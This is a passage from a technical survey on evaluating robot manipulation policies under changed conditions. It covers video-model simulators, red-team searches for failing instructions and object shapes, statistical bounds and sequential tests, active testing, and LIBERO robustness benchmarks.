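Choromanski and colleagues compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. For one policy, they tested four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small plush toy as a distractor, a large one, and a new object to pick up. The simulator predicted that the toys would affect success least, the background more and the new object most, and the real results largely matched. Across the four changes, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. With only four points, though, two unrelated sets of numbers would correlate at least that strongly about 7% of the time.

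The predicted success rates were also lower than the actual rates, both here and in ordinary scenes. A tester could use them to decide that new objects need more real trials than new backgrounds, but not to tell a customer how often the robot will succeed.

The videos can also suggest why a policy fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, a familiar object, instead. Many of the simulated failures with new objects were of this kind. An anomaly score would at best have marked the brush as unfamiliar, without showing that the robot would pick up something else.

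Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. They used a language model to help select hazardous scenes in which the instruction alone didn't make clear what was safe. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the robot was told to grab the block quickly. The simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. The simulator is useful here because it can reveal such problems without putting anyone at risk. However, the published examples don't show how often it misses a hazard, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

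### Newer simulators and their scores

Developers built many more of these simulators in 2026, and the reported agreement with reality is often high. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its video model on recordings of a robot playing by itself, and found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success across a range of policies. *ProWorld* (2026) predicts the robot's joint state as well as the images, and feeds both back to the policy. It found a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks.

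*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest figure, a correlation of 0.98 over six policies and 540 matched runs. But its video model generated each video from the first image and the full sequence of actions that the policy had produced. In a real prediction, the policy has to react to the generated images, and any error in them can change its next movement. Replaying actions avoids that problem but requires having the actions before the prediction starts, so the result doesn't show that the model could have replaced the real runs.

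Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be too high or too low. Veo's predictions were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the video models tested made the tasks easier than they really were. A tester can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error can vary between policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two video models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike.

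Automatic scoring can make the predictions even more optimistic. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a vision-language model to grade the videos from 0 to 5. On about 100 of them, the model's average grade was roughly one point higher than a person's.

### Can a video model be trusted outside its own training data?

A video model also learns from recordings, so, like the policy, it can be wrong about situations they don't cover. Suppose the canteen's 95 cm table is too high for the cup robot, and the video model's recordings also include no table above 90 cm. The policy might send the gripper 2 cm too low, and the video model might still show the gripper closing neatly around the cup, because that is what happened in nearly every recording.

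*ProWorld* uses the term "interaction hallucination" for this kind of error, where the robot misses an object but the video shows it rising anyway. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied it by spoiling movements that should succeed, for example with a weak grip or an early release. They tested twelve video model configurations and found that the videos often showed success where the movement should fail. Larger models did not reliably follow the robot's movements better, and a model could produce realistic pictures without following the movements accurately.

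Their explanation is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. The first image is then a strong clue to how the video will end, so the model can predict most of its training data well while giving too little weight to the robot's exact movements. If this is right, adding recordings of failures should help more than making the images sharper. Results from *DreamTrue* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. Its unimproved model tended to show missed grasps as successes, and further training on the consequences of different actions cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. However, the error was measured against a conventional physics simulator, again by replaying recorded actions.

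Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested in *WorldFailBench* whether a video model can find the point at which a policy starts to fail. In a conventional simulator, they changed an object's position, angle or size in small steps and looked for neighbouring steps between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 points. They selected 60 such pairs, measured them again with new random starts, and ran the same policies inside seven video models.

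The video model underestimated the change in success in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95%), and often got the direction wrong. The best model for each kind of change identified the harder of the two conditions in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for angle and 76% for size. Repeated runs in the conventional simulator did so in 95% to 100% of pairs.

In one task, a robot had to adjust a bottle. The policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle's angle changed from −60° to −80°. Of seven video models, four predicted that the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points, so a tester relying on any of them would have missed the failure.

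Zhang and colleagues also found that a video model can rank policies fairly well and still mispredict how they fail. The model with the best correlation for success rates, 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which each policy failed. An engineer who used it to decide what to fix might work on placing objects when the policy was actually failing to grasp them.

These boundary tests show that good agreement on average is not evidence of accuracy at the edge of a robot's abilities. They took place in simulation, and Veo was not one of the seven models, so they don't show how well Veo would do at that edge with a real robot. The agreement also depends on which policies the developers compared. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that moves into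 new states. A policy is likely to enter new states during out-of-distribution testing.

A developer can test the video model separately from the policy. *SC3-Eval* (2026) describes one way, using the same reversal of dishes and rubbish that Ai and colleagues used on π0.7. The destinations change, but the table, the objects and the form of the instruction stay the same. Each policy runs from 36 or 37 starting arrangements, once on the real robot and once in the video model. This tests whether the video model can handle a new goal, but not a higher table or a heavier cup, which would each need their own matched trials.

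Until such trials exist for the change being tested, a video model is safer for finding failures than for ruling them out. If it shows the cup robot hitting a 95 cm table, the tester has a reason to start with a lower table and limit the arm's force. The tester still has to run test B even if the video shows a clean grasp.

### Searching for instructions that cause failure

RoboART and the Veo simulator both test changes that somebody has already thought of. A computer can also search for changes itself if it can run the policy many times, which usually requires simulation.

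*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) searches for instructions that make a robot fail. A vision-language model receives a picture of the scene and a short description of the task, and writes several sets of instructions that a person might give. The program keeps the most varied set and runs the robot on it. It then gives the instructions that made the robot fail back to the vision-language model as examples for writing more.

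On CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks, the 3D-Diffuser policy succeeded in about 90% of trials with the benchmark's own instructions and 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, another set, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. Karnik and colleagues suspect that the policy did worse on RLBench because that benchmark's training instructions follow templates, while people wrote CALVIN's.

They also tested OpenVLA on picking up a Coke can. It succeeded in 76% of trials with the standard instruction and 31% with instructions generated by the language model. They didn't need the search here because the language model's first instructions were already hard enough. The failures had no obvious pattern. OpenVLA succeeded when told to grip the can gently and lift it off the surface, but failed when told to use its gripper to gently grasp the can.

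Faulty instructions cause some of the failures in such a list. For the task of pushing an object into a drawer, one generated instruction was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully." The robot succeeded in 7% of trials, but the instruction omits pushing the object in, so a robot that followed it exactly would also have failed. A person should read the instructions before anyone counts the failures.

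The search also tends to drift towards sentences that nobody would say, since those are the easiest way to confuse a robot. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to prevent this by changing what the search rewards. If p is the robot's success rate with an instruction, the instruction's score is

p(1 − p).

An instruction scores 0 if it always fails or always works, and scores highest, at 0.25, if it works half the time. The search therefore favors instructions near the limit of what the policy can follow. It also keeps the highest-scoring instruction in each of eight styles, such as slang, rare words or unnecessary detail, so that it doesn't find the same weakness repeatedly.

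People in a user study judged the resulting instructions more natural than those from earlier methods, and training on them made the policy succeed more often with wordings it had not seen. Some instructions are still odd, such as "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container". A failure on that sentence reveals something about the policy's vocabulary but probably doesn't matter for a robot working in a canteen.

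### Searching for shapes that cause failure

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to objects. The program starts with a 3D model of an object that the robot handles well. A vision-language model or a person selects a few points on the surface to move and others to keep in place. The program shifts the movable points by random amounts, bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit, and tests the robot on many such shapes in simulation. It keeps the shapes on which the robot succeeds least often, varies them a little and repeats the process.

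On 22 household objects, the search reduced a grasping program's success by an average of 76% relative to the original shapes. Random bending with the same choice of points reduced it by 65%, so most of the drop came from changing the shape at all, and the search made it somewhat larger. When Goel and colleagues limited how far the points could move, the reduction was still 58%.

They then 3D-printed some of the shapes and tested them on real arms, with 40 trials for each plug and 20 for each household object. For the plugs, they also trained the controller further on the difficult shape in simulation and tested it again.

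| Printed object | Success with original shape | Success with changed shape | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, shape 1 | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Plug, shape 2 | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | Not tested |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | Not tested |

The real robots failed on the shapes that the simulation had picked out, which is better evidence than most searches for failures offer. But the policies were a grasp predictor and specialised controllers rather than VLAs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a robot like π0.7 would perform.

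None of these searches estimates how often a robot will fail in ordinary use. The program chose the plug because it was difficult, and a robot that succeeds with it 22.5% of the time could still be nearly perfect on every plug in a factory. To judge how much the failure matters, someone has to find out whether the factory uses plugs with similar shapes.

The last column of the table shows whether it is still possible to handle the changed object. A controller with further training inserted the first plug in 90% of trials, so the original controller's failures were not due to a shape that was impossible to insert. Goel and colleagues have no such check for the bottle and the screwdriver, but an operator could do one by trying to pick them up with the same arm and gripper.

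## How many trials are needed, and which should come next?

Goel and colleagues ran 20 trials on each printed household object. Robot tests are often about that small because a person has to reset the scene after every trial. A success rate from 20 trials is only a rough estimate, and knowing how rough it is helps a tester decide whether to run more trials and in which conditions.

### What 20 trials can show

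Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 13 of 20 trials on an 82 cm table. The observed success rate is 65%, but robots with quite different true rates could easily produce the same result. If p is the true rate and the trials are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in n trials is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. At p = 40.8%, the probabilities of 13 to 20 successes add up to 2.5%. At p = 84.6%, the probabilities of 0 to 13 successes add up to 2.5%. These two values are the ends of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. If testers calculated such intervals for many robots, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

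The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for experiments with ten trials each, is slightly narrower here and needs only a calculator. If q is the observed rate and z = 1.96, its ends are

[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 13 successes in 20 trials, this comes to (0.746 ± 0.230) ÷ 1.192, or 43% to 82%.

A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. A robot with failure rate f gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence:

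f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 trials, f is 13.9%, so a robot that has never failed might still drop about every seventh cup.

| Trials | 95% Wilson interval if 65% succeed | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% to 82% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 55% to 74% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60% to 70% | 0.7% |

Running four times as many trials makes the confidence interval for the failure rate about half as wide. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials in a row without a failure.

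All these figures assume independent trials. *Physical AI* notes that a shared set-up, the same operator or continuous operation can make trials correlated. If a lamp shines into the camera all afternoon, 20 failures under that lamp may have a single cause.

### Bounds on a policy's whole range of performance

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) developed bounds for policies in changed conditions. Their robot had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. It succeeded in 4 of 50 trials when another red object was in view, and in 38 of 50 when the added objects were other colours.

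A decision about deployment usually depends on how low the true success rate could be, so Vincent and colleagues put all of the 5% risk of error on the low side. Their 95% lower bounds were 3.5% with the red object and 64.1% with the others. A customer who needs a 60% success rate could accept the second setting but not the first. The method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the bound slightly tighter than Clopper–Pearson. Because that number is random, two testers with the same results can report slightly different bounds.

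A yes-or-no result hides how badly a trial went, and so does an average. One policy might score 8 out of 10 every time, while another scores 10 in four trials out of five and 0 in the fifth. Both average 8. Vincent and colleagues therefore also bound the whole distribution of scores. Let F(x) be the true share of trials that score x or less, and Fₙ(x) the share in the n trials that the tester ran. With 95% confidence,

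F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + ε for every score x at once.

A standard formula gives ε = √(ln 20 ÷ 2n), which is 0.17 for n = 50 trials. If 5 of the 50 trials scored 2 or less, at most 10% + 17% = 27% of all trials under those conditions should score that low. Vincent and colleagues calculate ε exactly and get a somewhat smaller value.

They checked both kinds of bound on five simulated tasks after changing the colours of objects or surroundings. Over 100 repetitions with 40 trials each, the 95% bounds held between 90% and 97% of the time. The colour changes did a lot of harm in two tasks and little in the other three, and it would have been hard to guess which. Each bound applies only to the conditions of its trials, so a bound for a blue cube doesn't apply to a green one.

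### Comparing two success rates

Out-of-distribution tests usually compare two success rates, such as one policy's rates on a familiar table and on a higher one. According to *Physical AI*, telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials in each condition, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real one. The same calculation for 60% and 80% gives 82 trials in each condition.

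In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), policy A succeeds in 15 of 18 trials of a pancake task and policy B in 11 of 17. The gap is more than 18 percentage points, but according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that B is the better policy. With ten times as many trials, the same success rates would clearly show that A is better.

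It helps to run both policies from the same starting arrangements and compare them only on those where one succeeds and the other fails, since the rest don't show which policy is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that detecting a 20-point difference in success rate takes 57 pairs of trials if the policies get different results from about 30% of the arrangements. If they disagree more often, more pairs are needed.

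A test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate ends up with a higher one if evaluators run 20 pairs, find no clear difference, then run ten more and test again, because each extra test is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test called STEP that can be applied after every pair without raising that rate.

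The tester first sets a maximum number of pairs, say 50, and a total false-alarm risk, say 5%. STEP spreads the risk evenly, at 0.1% per pair. Before the first trial, a program works out how likely two equally good policies are to reach each possible combination of successes. It then marks combinations at which the test will stop and declare a winner, as many as the risk allows. During the test, the tester only has to check whether the current totals are marked.

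| Comparison | Success rates in the full data | Trials of each before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel: less and more training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Wiping up a spill: familiar and new towel and mug | 80% and 28% | 8 to 13 |
| Carrot on plate: distractors in 20% and 40% of trials | 68% and 59% | Undecided after 100 |
| Carrot on plate: the VLAs Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |

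The ranges come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials. For the spill, STEP would have saved at least 37 of the 50 trials in each condition. The "undecided" result doesn't mean that the distractors were harmless. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the tester would have to allow for up to 500 trials in each condition to be confident of the difference, if the true rates were the observed ones.

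STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit, with a method that works like a series of bets. The evidence that policy B is better than policy A starts at 1, and after each pair of trials a program multiplies it by

1 + ξ(score of B − score of A),

where the scores run from 0 to 1 and the program sets the stake ξ from earlier results. If B scores 0.9, A scores 0.3 and ξ is 0.5, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.3. The test stops when the evidence reaches 20. If B is no better than A, the bets don't gain on average, and the probability of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. On data from earlier evaluations, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests of success alone. The saving is worth having only if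 partial credit measures something useful, unlike the points for opening and closing doors in the reversed fridge task.

### Blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute put much of this into practice in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, fine-tuned it on individual tasks, and compared each fine-tuned policy with one trained only on the same task. The comparison took 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

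Each policy had 50 trials on each real task in each condition. The operator set up a starting arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image, then ran every policy from it without knowing which one was running. The order was random so that gradual changes in the set-up would affect all the policies about equally. Other people later rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the operators about success in 2.3% of the trials they rechecked.

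In simulation, the changed conditions included new lighting, camera positions, colours and textures, and sometimes distractors. The real-robot tests used new objects and clutter, or a robot station where no demonstrations of the task had been collected. Success rates were lower on most tasks under the changed conditions. Of 16 simulated tasks from the broad training data, the broadly trained policies were detectably better than the single-task policies on 3 under nominal conditions and on 10 under changed conditions. In the real trials, they were detectably better in 2 of 3 comparisons under nominal conditions and 2 of 5 under changed conditions.

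The rise from 3 to 10 is good evidence that broad training made the policies more robust to these changes, and the gap in average success also widened. But the counts don't show how often the robots succeeded, since a detectable difference could be between 90% and 75% or between 30% and 15%.

The success rate under nominal conditions is not always an upper limit, because changed conditions occasionally removed a problem. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the broadly trained policy succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 nominal trials, because the robot never moved from its starting pose in 89 of them. It didn't freeze this way under changed conditions.

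The study by Barreiros and colleagues was better suited to comparing policies than to finding their limits. The team tried many kinds of change informally and avoided those that would make many trials fail, since two policies that both fail are hard to tell apart. They also didn't repeat the training to measure how much results vary between training runs. They write that even with 50 trials, an interval is generally 20 to 30 points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

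### Letting the results choose the next trial

Fifty trials per condition soon become too many to run when several factors vary. A simulator can reduce the number somewhat if the tester corrects its bias with a few matched real trials, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes. Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 runs. On 20 arrangements tested both in simulation and in reality, the simulated robot succeeds 17 times and the real one 13 times. The simulator overestimates success by 20 percentage points on those arrangements, so the corrected estimate is 60%. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, such corrections reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if simulated and real results agree closely, and not at all if they are unrelated.

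Active testing instead uses the results so far to decide which trial to run next. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried it on a UR5e arm running π0. The three tasks were picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. The object could be at any of 121 grid positions, on a table at one of three heights, with the main camera in one of three places. That makes 1,089 combinations, of which 804 were usable for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third.

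The demonstrations covered two opposite quarters of the table, the lowest and highest table heights, and two of the camera positions. The tests therefore included the other two quarters, a table height between the lowest and highest, and a camera position between the two used in the demonstrations.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested combination from the scores of similar ones, and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It measures the similarity of combinations x and x′ as

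k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−r²), with r² = sum over factors of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ÷ ℓᵢ².

Here σ² is the variance of the scores before any trials, and the length scale ℓᵢ is roughly how far factor i must change before the scores stop resembling each other. The program learns both from the trials. Measuring scores relative to their average,

predicted score = **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**y**

variance = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**k**.

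The list **y** holds the scores so far, **k** holds the similarity of the new combination to each tested one, and K holds the similarities among the tested ones. σₙ² is the variance of the noise in a score, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of earlier scores, where similar combinations count for more and near-duplicates share their weight. The prediction's variance shrinks as the tester tries combinations closer to x.

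### One round of active testing

In a made-up case, σ² = 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the length scales are 20 cm for position and 5 cm for table height. One trial has been run so far, and it scored 1 point above average. Three combinations remain, all with the same camera.

| Candidate | Difference from the tested combination | r² | Similarity | Predicted score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
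| A | Object 10 cm away | 0.25 | 0.78 | +0.71 | 0.45 |
| B | Object 10 cm away, table 5 cm higher | 1.25 | 0.29 | +0.26 | 0.93 |
| C | Object 40 cm away | 4.00 | 0.02 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

For candidate A, the similarity is exp(−0.25) = 0.78, the prediction is 0.78 ÷ 1.1 = 0.71, and the variance is 1 − 0.78² ÷ 1.1 = 0.45. The simplest rule is to test the candidate with the greatest variance, which is C. The tester moves the object there, runs the robot and enters the score. If C scores 1 point below average and lies in the same direction as A, the prediction for A drops from 0.71 to 0.62. B now has the greatest variance, so the tester tries it next.

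Liao and colleagues tried several rules for choosing. One that did well, called BALD, picks the combination with the highest value of

H(score) − average of H(score | model version),

where H is entropy, used here as a measure of uncertainty. The value is high when different versions of the model, each consistent with the results so far, confidently predict different scores. It is low when all versions agree that the score is simply noisy, because another trial there would teach the model little. In the example above, with fixed settings and equal noise everywhere, BALD would also choose C.

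### How many trials active testing saved

Liao and colleagues ran the robot on every usable combination, 2,331 real trials in all, so that they could check predictions against true results. They then simulated active testing on the stored results, starting with 30 random trials and choosing up to 70 more. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process to 100 random trials. Active testing typically matched the random method's best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The most effective version used a group of four neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and chose trials with BALD.

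A trial took about a minute, so the saving in this experiment would have been 20 to 40 minutes. The saving would matter more for a task that takes 15 minutes to reset. The experimenters ran only one trial per combination, because the policy seemed to behave consistently when they repeated a trial. If a policy succeeds only half the time from the same arrangement, one score would not be a reliable "right answer" for that arrangement.

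Object position affected the scores most, camera position slightly less and table height least. This ranking could change with other distances. The new object positions were about 15 cm from the familiar quarters, the new camera position was about 75 cm from the familiar ones, and the new table height differed by only 2.5 cm, with demonstrations both above and below it. Changing two factors together lowered the score by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

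### Using the results to decide what to record

Liao and colleagues also used the test results to choose new demonstrations for the cup and pot tasks. In one strategy, they recorded demonstrations at the combinations where the robot had failed during active testing. In the other, they chose combinations, tested or not, where the model confidently predicted a low score. They used the same number of combinations for each strategy, then retrained the policy and tested it on the whole set.

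Recording at observed failures raised the average cup score by 0.61 points out of 3, compared with 0.45 for recording at predicted failures, although the predicted failures had lower scores to begin with. In the pot task, recording at observed failures also led to larger gains for every pairing of table height and camera. Each strategy had only one run per task, so luck may explain part of the difference.

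The new demonstrations nearly always helped or did no harm at the combinations where the experimenters recorded them. Most other combinations didn't improve, and a few got worse. In the pot task, the predicted failures were mostly on the lowest table, yet scores rose more on the highest one. A team that records new demonstrations therefore has to retest both the conditions it meant to fix and the ones that worked before.

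### How a smooth model can miss an abrupt failure

The Gaussian process assumes that similar combinations have similar scores, which is sometimes false for robots. In one simulated task described earlier, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%.

Suppose the cup robot scores 1 point above average on tables of 90 and 96 cm but fails at 94 cm because of a lamp's reflection. With a length scale of 6 cm and the same noise as before, the model predicts a score of 1.05 above average at 94 cm, with a variance of only 0.15. The prediction is wrong, but because its variance is so low, a tester who follows the rule for choosing trials will test somewhere else.

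Average error, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide this mistake too, because it stays small if the model is right about 790 combinations and badly wrong about 10. Liao and colleagues tested only three table heights, so their experiment couldn't reveal a failure confined to a narrow range between two of them.

A tester can hold back part of the budget for trials that the model doesn't choose. Some can be random, and others can go where there is a physical reason to expect a sudden change, such as the height at which the gripper would touch the table or the distance at which the arm runs out of reach. If the results often contradict the model's predictions, its length scales are probably too long.

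### Why chosen trials don't give a deployment success rate

Like red teaming, active testing is limited because it doesn't choose conditions in proportion to how often a customer would meet them. Similarly, the overall success rate that Gao and colleagues report for perturbed tasks depends on which perturbations they chose.

Suppose 90% of the canteen's tables are of familiar heights and 10% are higher. The tester is curious about the high ones and runs 80 trials there, with 24 successes, and 20 trials on familiar tables, with 19 successes. The overall result is 43 out of 100. To estimate the rate in the canteen, the tester has to weight each condition by how often it occurs there:

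estimated success = sum of (share of deployment × success rate in that condition).

This gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%, more than twice the raw figure.

Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still less precise than 100 trials could make it. Its standard error, a measure of the typical chance error in an estimate, is about 4.4 points, and nearly all of that comes from the 20 familiar trials. With 90 familiar trials and 10 on high tables, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. The tester would then know much less about the high tables, so it is often better to plan separate trials for finding failures and for estimating the overall rate.

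Liao and colleagues wanted accurate predictions for every combination rather than an accurate average. A tester could average the model's predictions, weighted by how often each combination occurs in the canteen, but the average would miss any failure that the model had smoothed away. Weighting also can't make up for missing trials. If a tenth of the tables stand by a sunny window and the tester has tried none of them, the canteen's success rate could vary by up to 10 percentage points depending on how the robot performs there.

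## How far does performance fall outside the training data?

If nobody has tested the cup robot beside the sunny window, the tester can at least look up how much performance other robots lost under similar changes. The largest measurements come from simulation, and many use LIBERO, the set of tabletop tasks mentioned earlier. Its standard test has 40 tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 50 trials per task. By 2025, several models had succeeded in more than 95% of these 2,000 trials.

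### Two harder versions of LIBERO

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests a robot on the tasks it trained on, with the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals. The objects start only slightly away from their positions in the demonstrations, so a policy can do well by memorizing one movement per scene. *MINERVA* (2026) describes a policy with about a million parameters, thousands of times fewer than π0.7, that still reached about 95% on LIBERO. It can't process language, so it receives a task number instead of an instruction. When the lighting changed, it succeeded in at most 6.5% of trials.

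Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with changes to the look or size of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to zero or nearly zero when the objects were moved or the task was changed. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite with objects in new positions, while OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%.

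The robots' movements suggest why performance falls. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the experimenters removed the bottle, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It also carried out the usual task when given the meaningless instruction "xxx". The second result is weaker evidence of a fault, because no demonstration had shown the robot how to respond to such an instruction.

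Part of the collapse came from the test. According to *RoboDuo* (2026), LIBERO-PRO's official leaderboard gives the robot the original instruction but scores it on the changed task. If the instruction names the soup and the scoring rule requires the sauce, a robot that obeys will fail. Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of a task change also keeps the old instruction. The near-zero scores for new tasks are therefore poor evidence of whether the models could follow a new instruction. The results for moved objects don't have this problem.

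In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and variants on LIBERO, making seven kinds of change to it one at a time. The models succeeded in 91% of trials on average when nothing was changed. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Change | Average success | Average fall in points | Smallest and largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside camera moved or refocused on a wider or narrower view | 28% | 62 | 19 to 91 |
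| Robot starts in a different pose | 31% | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Blur and other image noise | 51% | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Distractors added or target moved | 61% | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 61% | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Instruction reworded | 65% | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background textures | 68% | 23 | 3 to 65 |

The wide ranges partly reflect which cameras each model uses. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 60% of trials with the outside camera moved, but a variant without the wrist camera succeeded in only 17%. Moving the outside camera doesn't change the wrist view. The wrist view also helps in poor light. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside view with a black image, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

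The fourth row combines a mild change with a severe one. Several models' performance fell slightly when extra objects appeared on the table, but much more when the target was in a new place.

Rewording the instructions may lower success rates only slightly because the models pay little attention to them. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with no instruction. When the instruction and the goal both switched to another object in the same scene, its success rate dropped nearly to zero, and the models often went for the original object.

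### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on LIBERO and 82.5% on the 10,030 changed versions in LIBERO-Plus, without training on the changes. For another model, *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.8% and 80.0%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus after training on the official demonstrations. These three scores fall by 10 to 17 points, whereas π0 lost 78 points in 2025 when the camera moved and 88 when the robot started in a different pose.

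Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AXIS*, reached 88.8% with π0.5, compared with 83.9% without their extra training data. They first trained the model on simulated demonstrations that people had recorded through a web browser, and used software to vary the camera, lighting and object positions. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 500 trials, so chance could explain a good part of the 5-point gain. The kind of data seems to have made a bigger difference, since an equal number of demonstrations from RoboCasa365, another simulated dataset, left π0.5 well below its score with no extra data. But the AXIS data already varied the camera and lighting, so those changes were less new to this model than to the 2025 models.

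An overall score also depends on how large the changes are. LIBERO-Plus sorts its changed tasks into five difficulty levels. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% overall for a model trained only on the original LIBERO, with 80.4% at the easiest level and 53.3% at the hardest.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on LIBERO-PRO and compared its results with earlier published results for π0.5. The model takes camera images as input, reasons in text and then outputs the next position for the gripper. It learned by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations.

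| Change in LIBERO-PRO | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Objects with a new look | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Instruction reworded | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Average | 53.3% | 62.1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the difference, because the π0.5 results come from Zhou and colleagues, who changed the task but kept the old instruction. In the first two rows, π0.5 averages about 11%. *RoboDuo* tested π0.5 on the same two kinds of change with instructions that matched the goals, and found an average of 32%. The two tests may have used different versions of π0.5, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. A program that checked the robot's attempts and helped it recover raised the average in *RoboDuo* from 32% to 39%.

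The reasoning model's success rate on unchanged LIBERO is only 74.4%. From that baseline, it fell by about 17 points each on new tasks and swapped positions, 14 with reworded instructions and 1 when objects looked different. It fell much less than π0.5's when positions changed, but π0.5 is more reliable on familiar tasks, so a customer whose tables always look the same might still prefer π0.5.

### Changes left by earlier steps

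A robot doing a long task changes the scene as it works. Suppose it puts a potato in a bowl and then has to move the bowl to a cabinet. The bowl now holds a potato, but it may have been empty in every demonstration of moving it. In *BOSS*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes affect performance.

The simplest challenge consisted of 44 single-step tasks from LIBERO with one change to each, such as an open drawer or an object in a container. The change didn't block the step, so the robot could still complete it with the same movement. Three small behaviour-cloning policies and OpenVLA were tested, all without a wrist camera.

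| Policy | Share of tasks that got worse | Average relative drop on those tasks | Success on all changed tasks | The same after training on more varied images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-RESNET-RNN | 68% | 67% | 25% | 31% |
| BC-RESNET-T | 66% | 35% | 67% | 54% |
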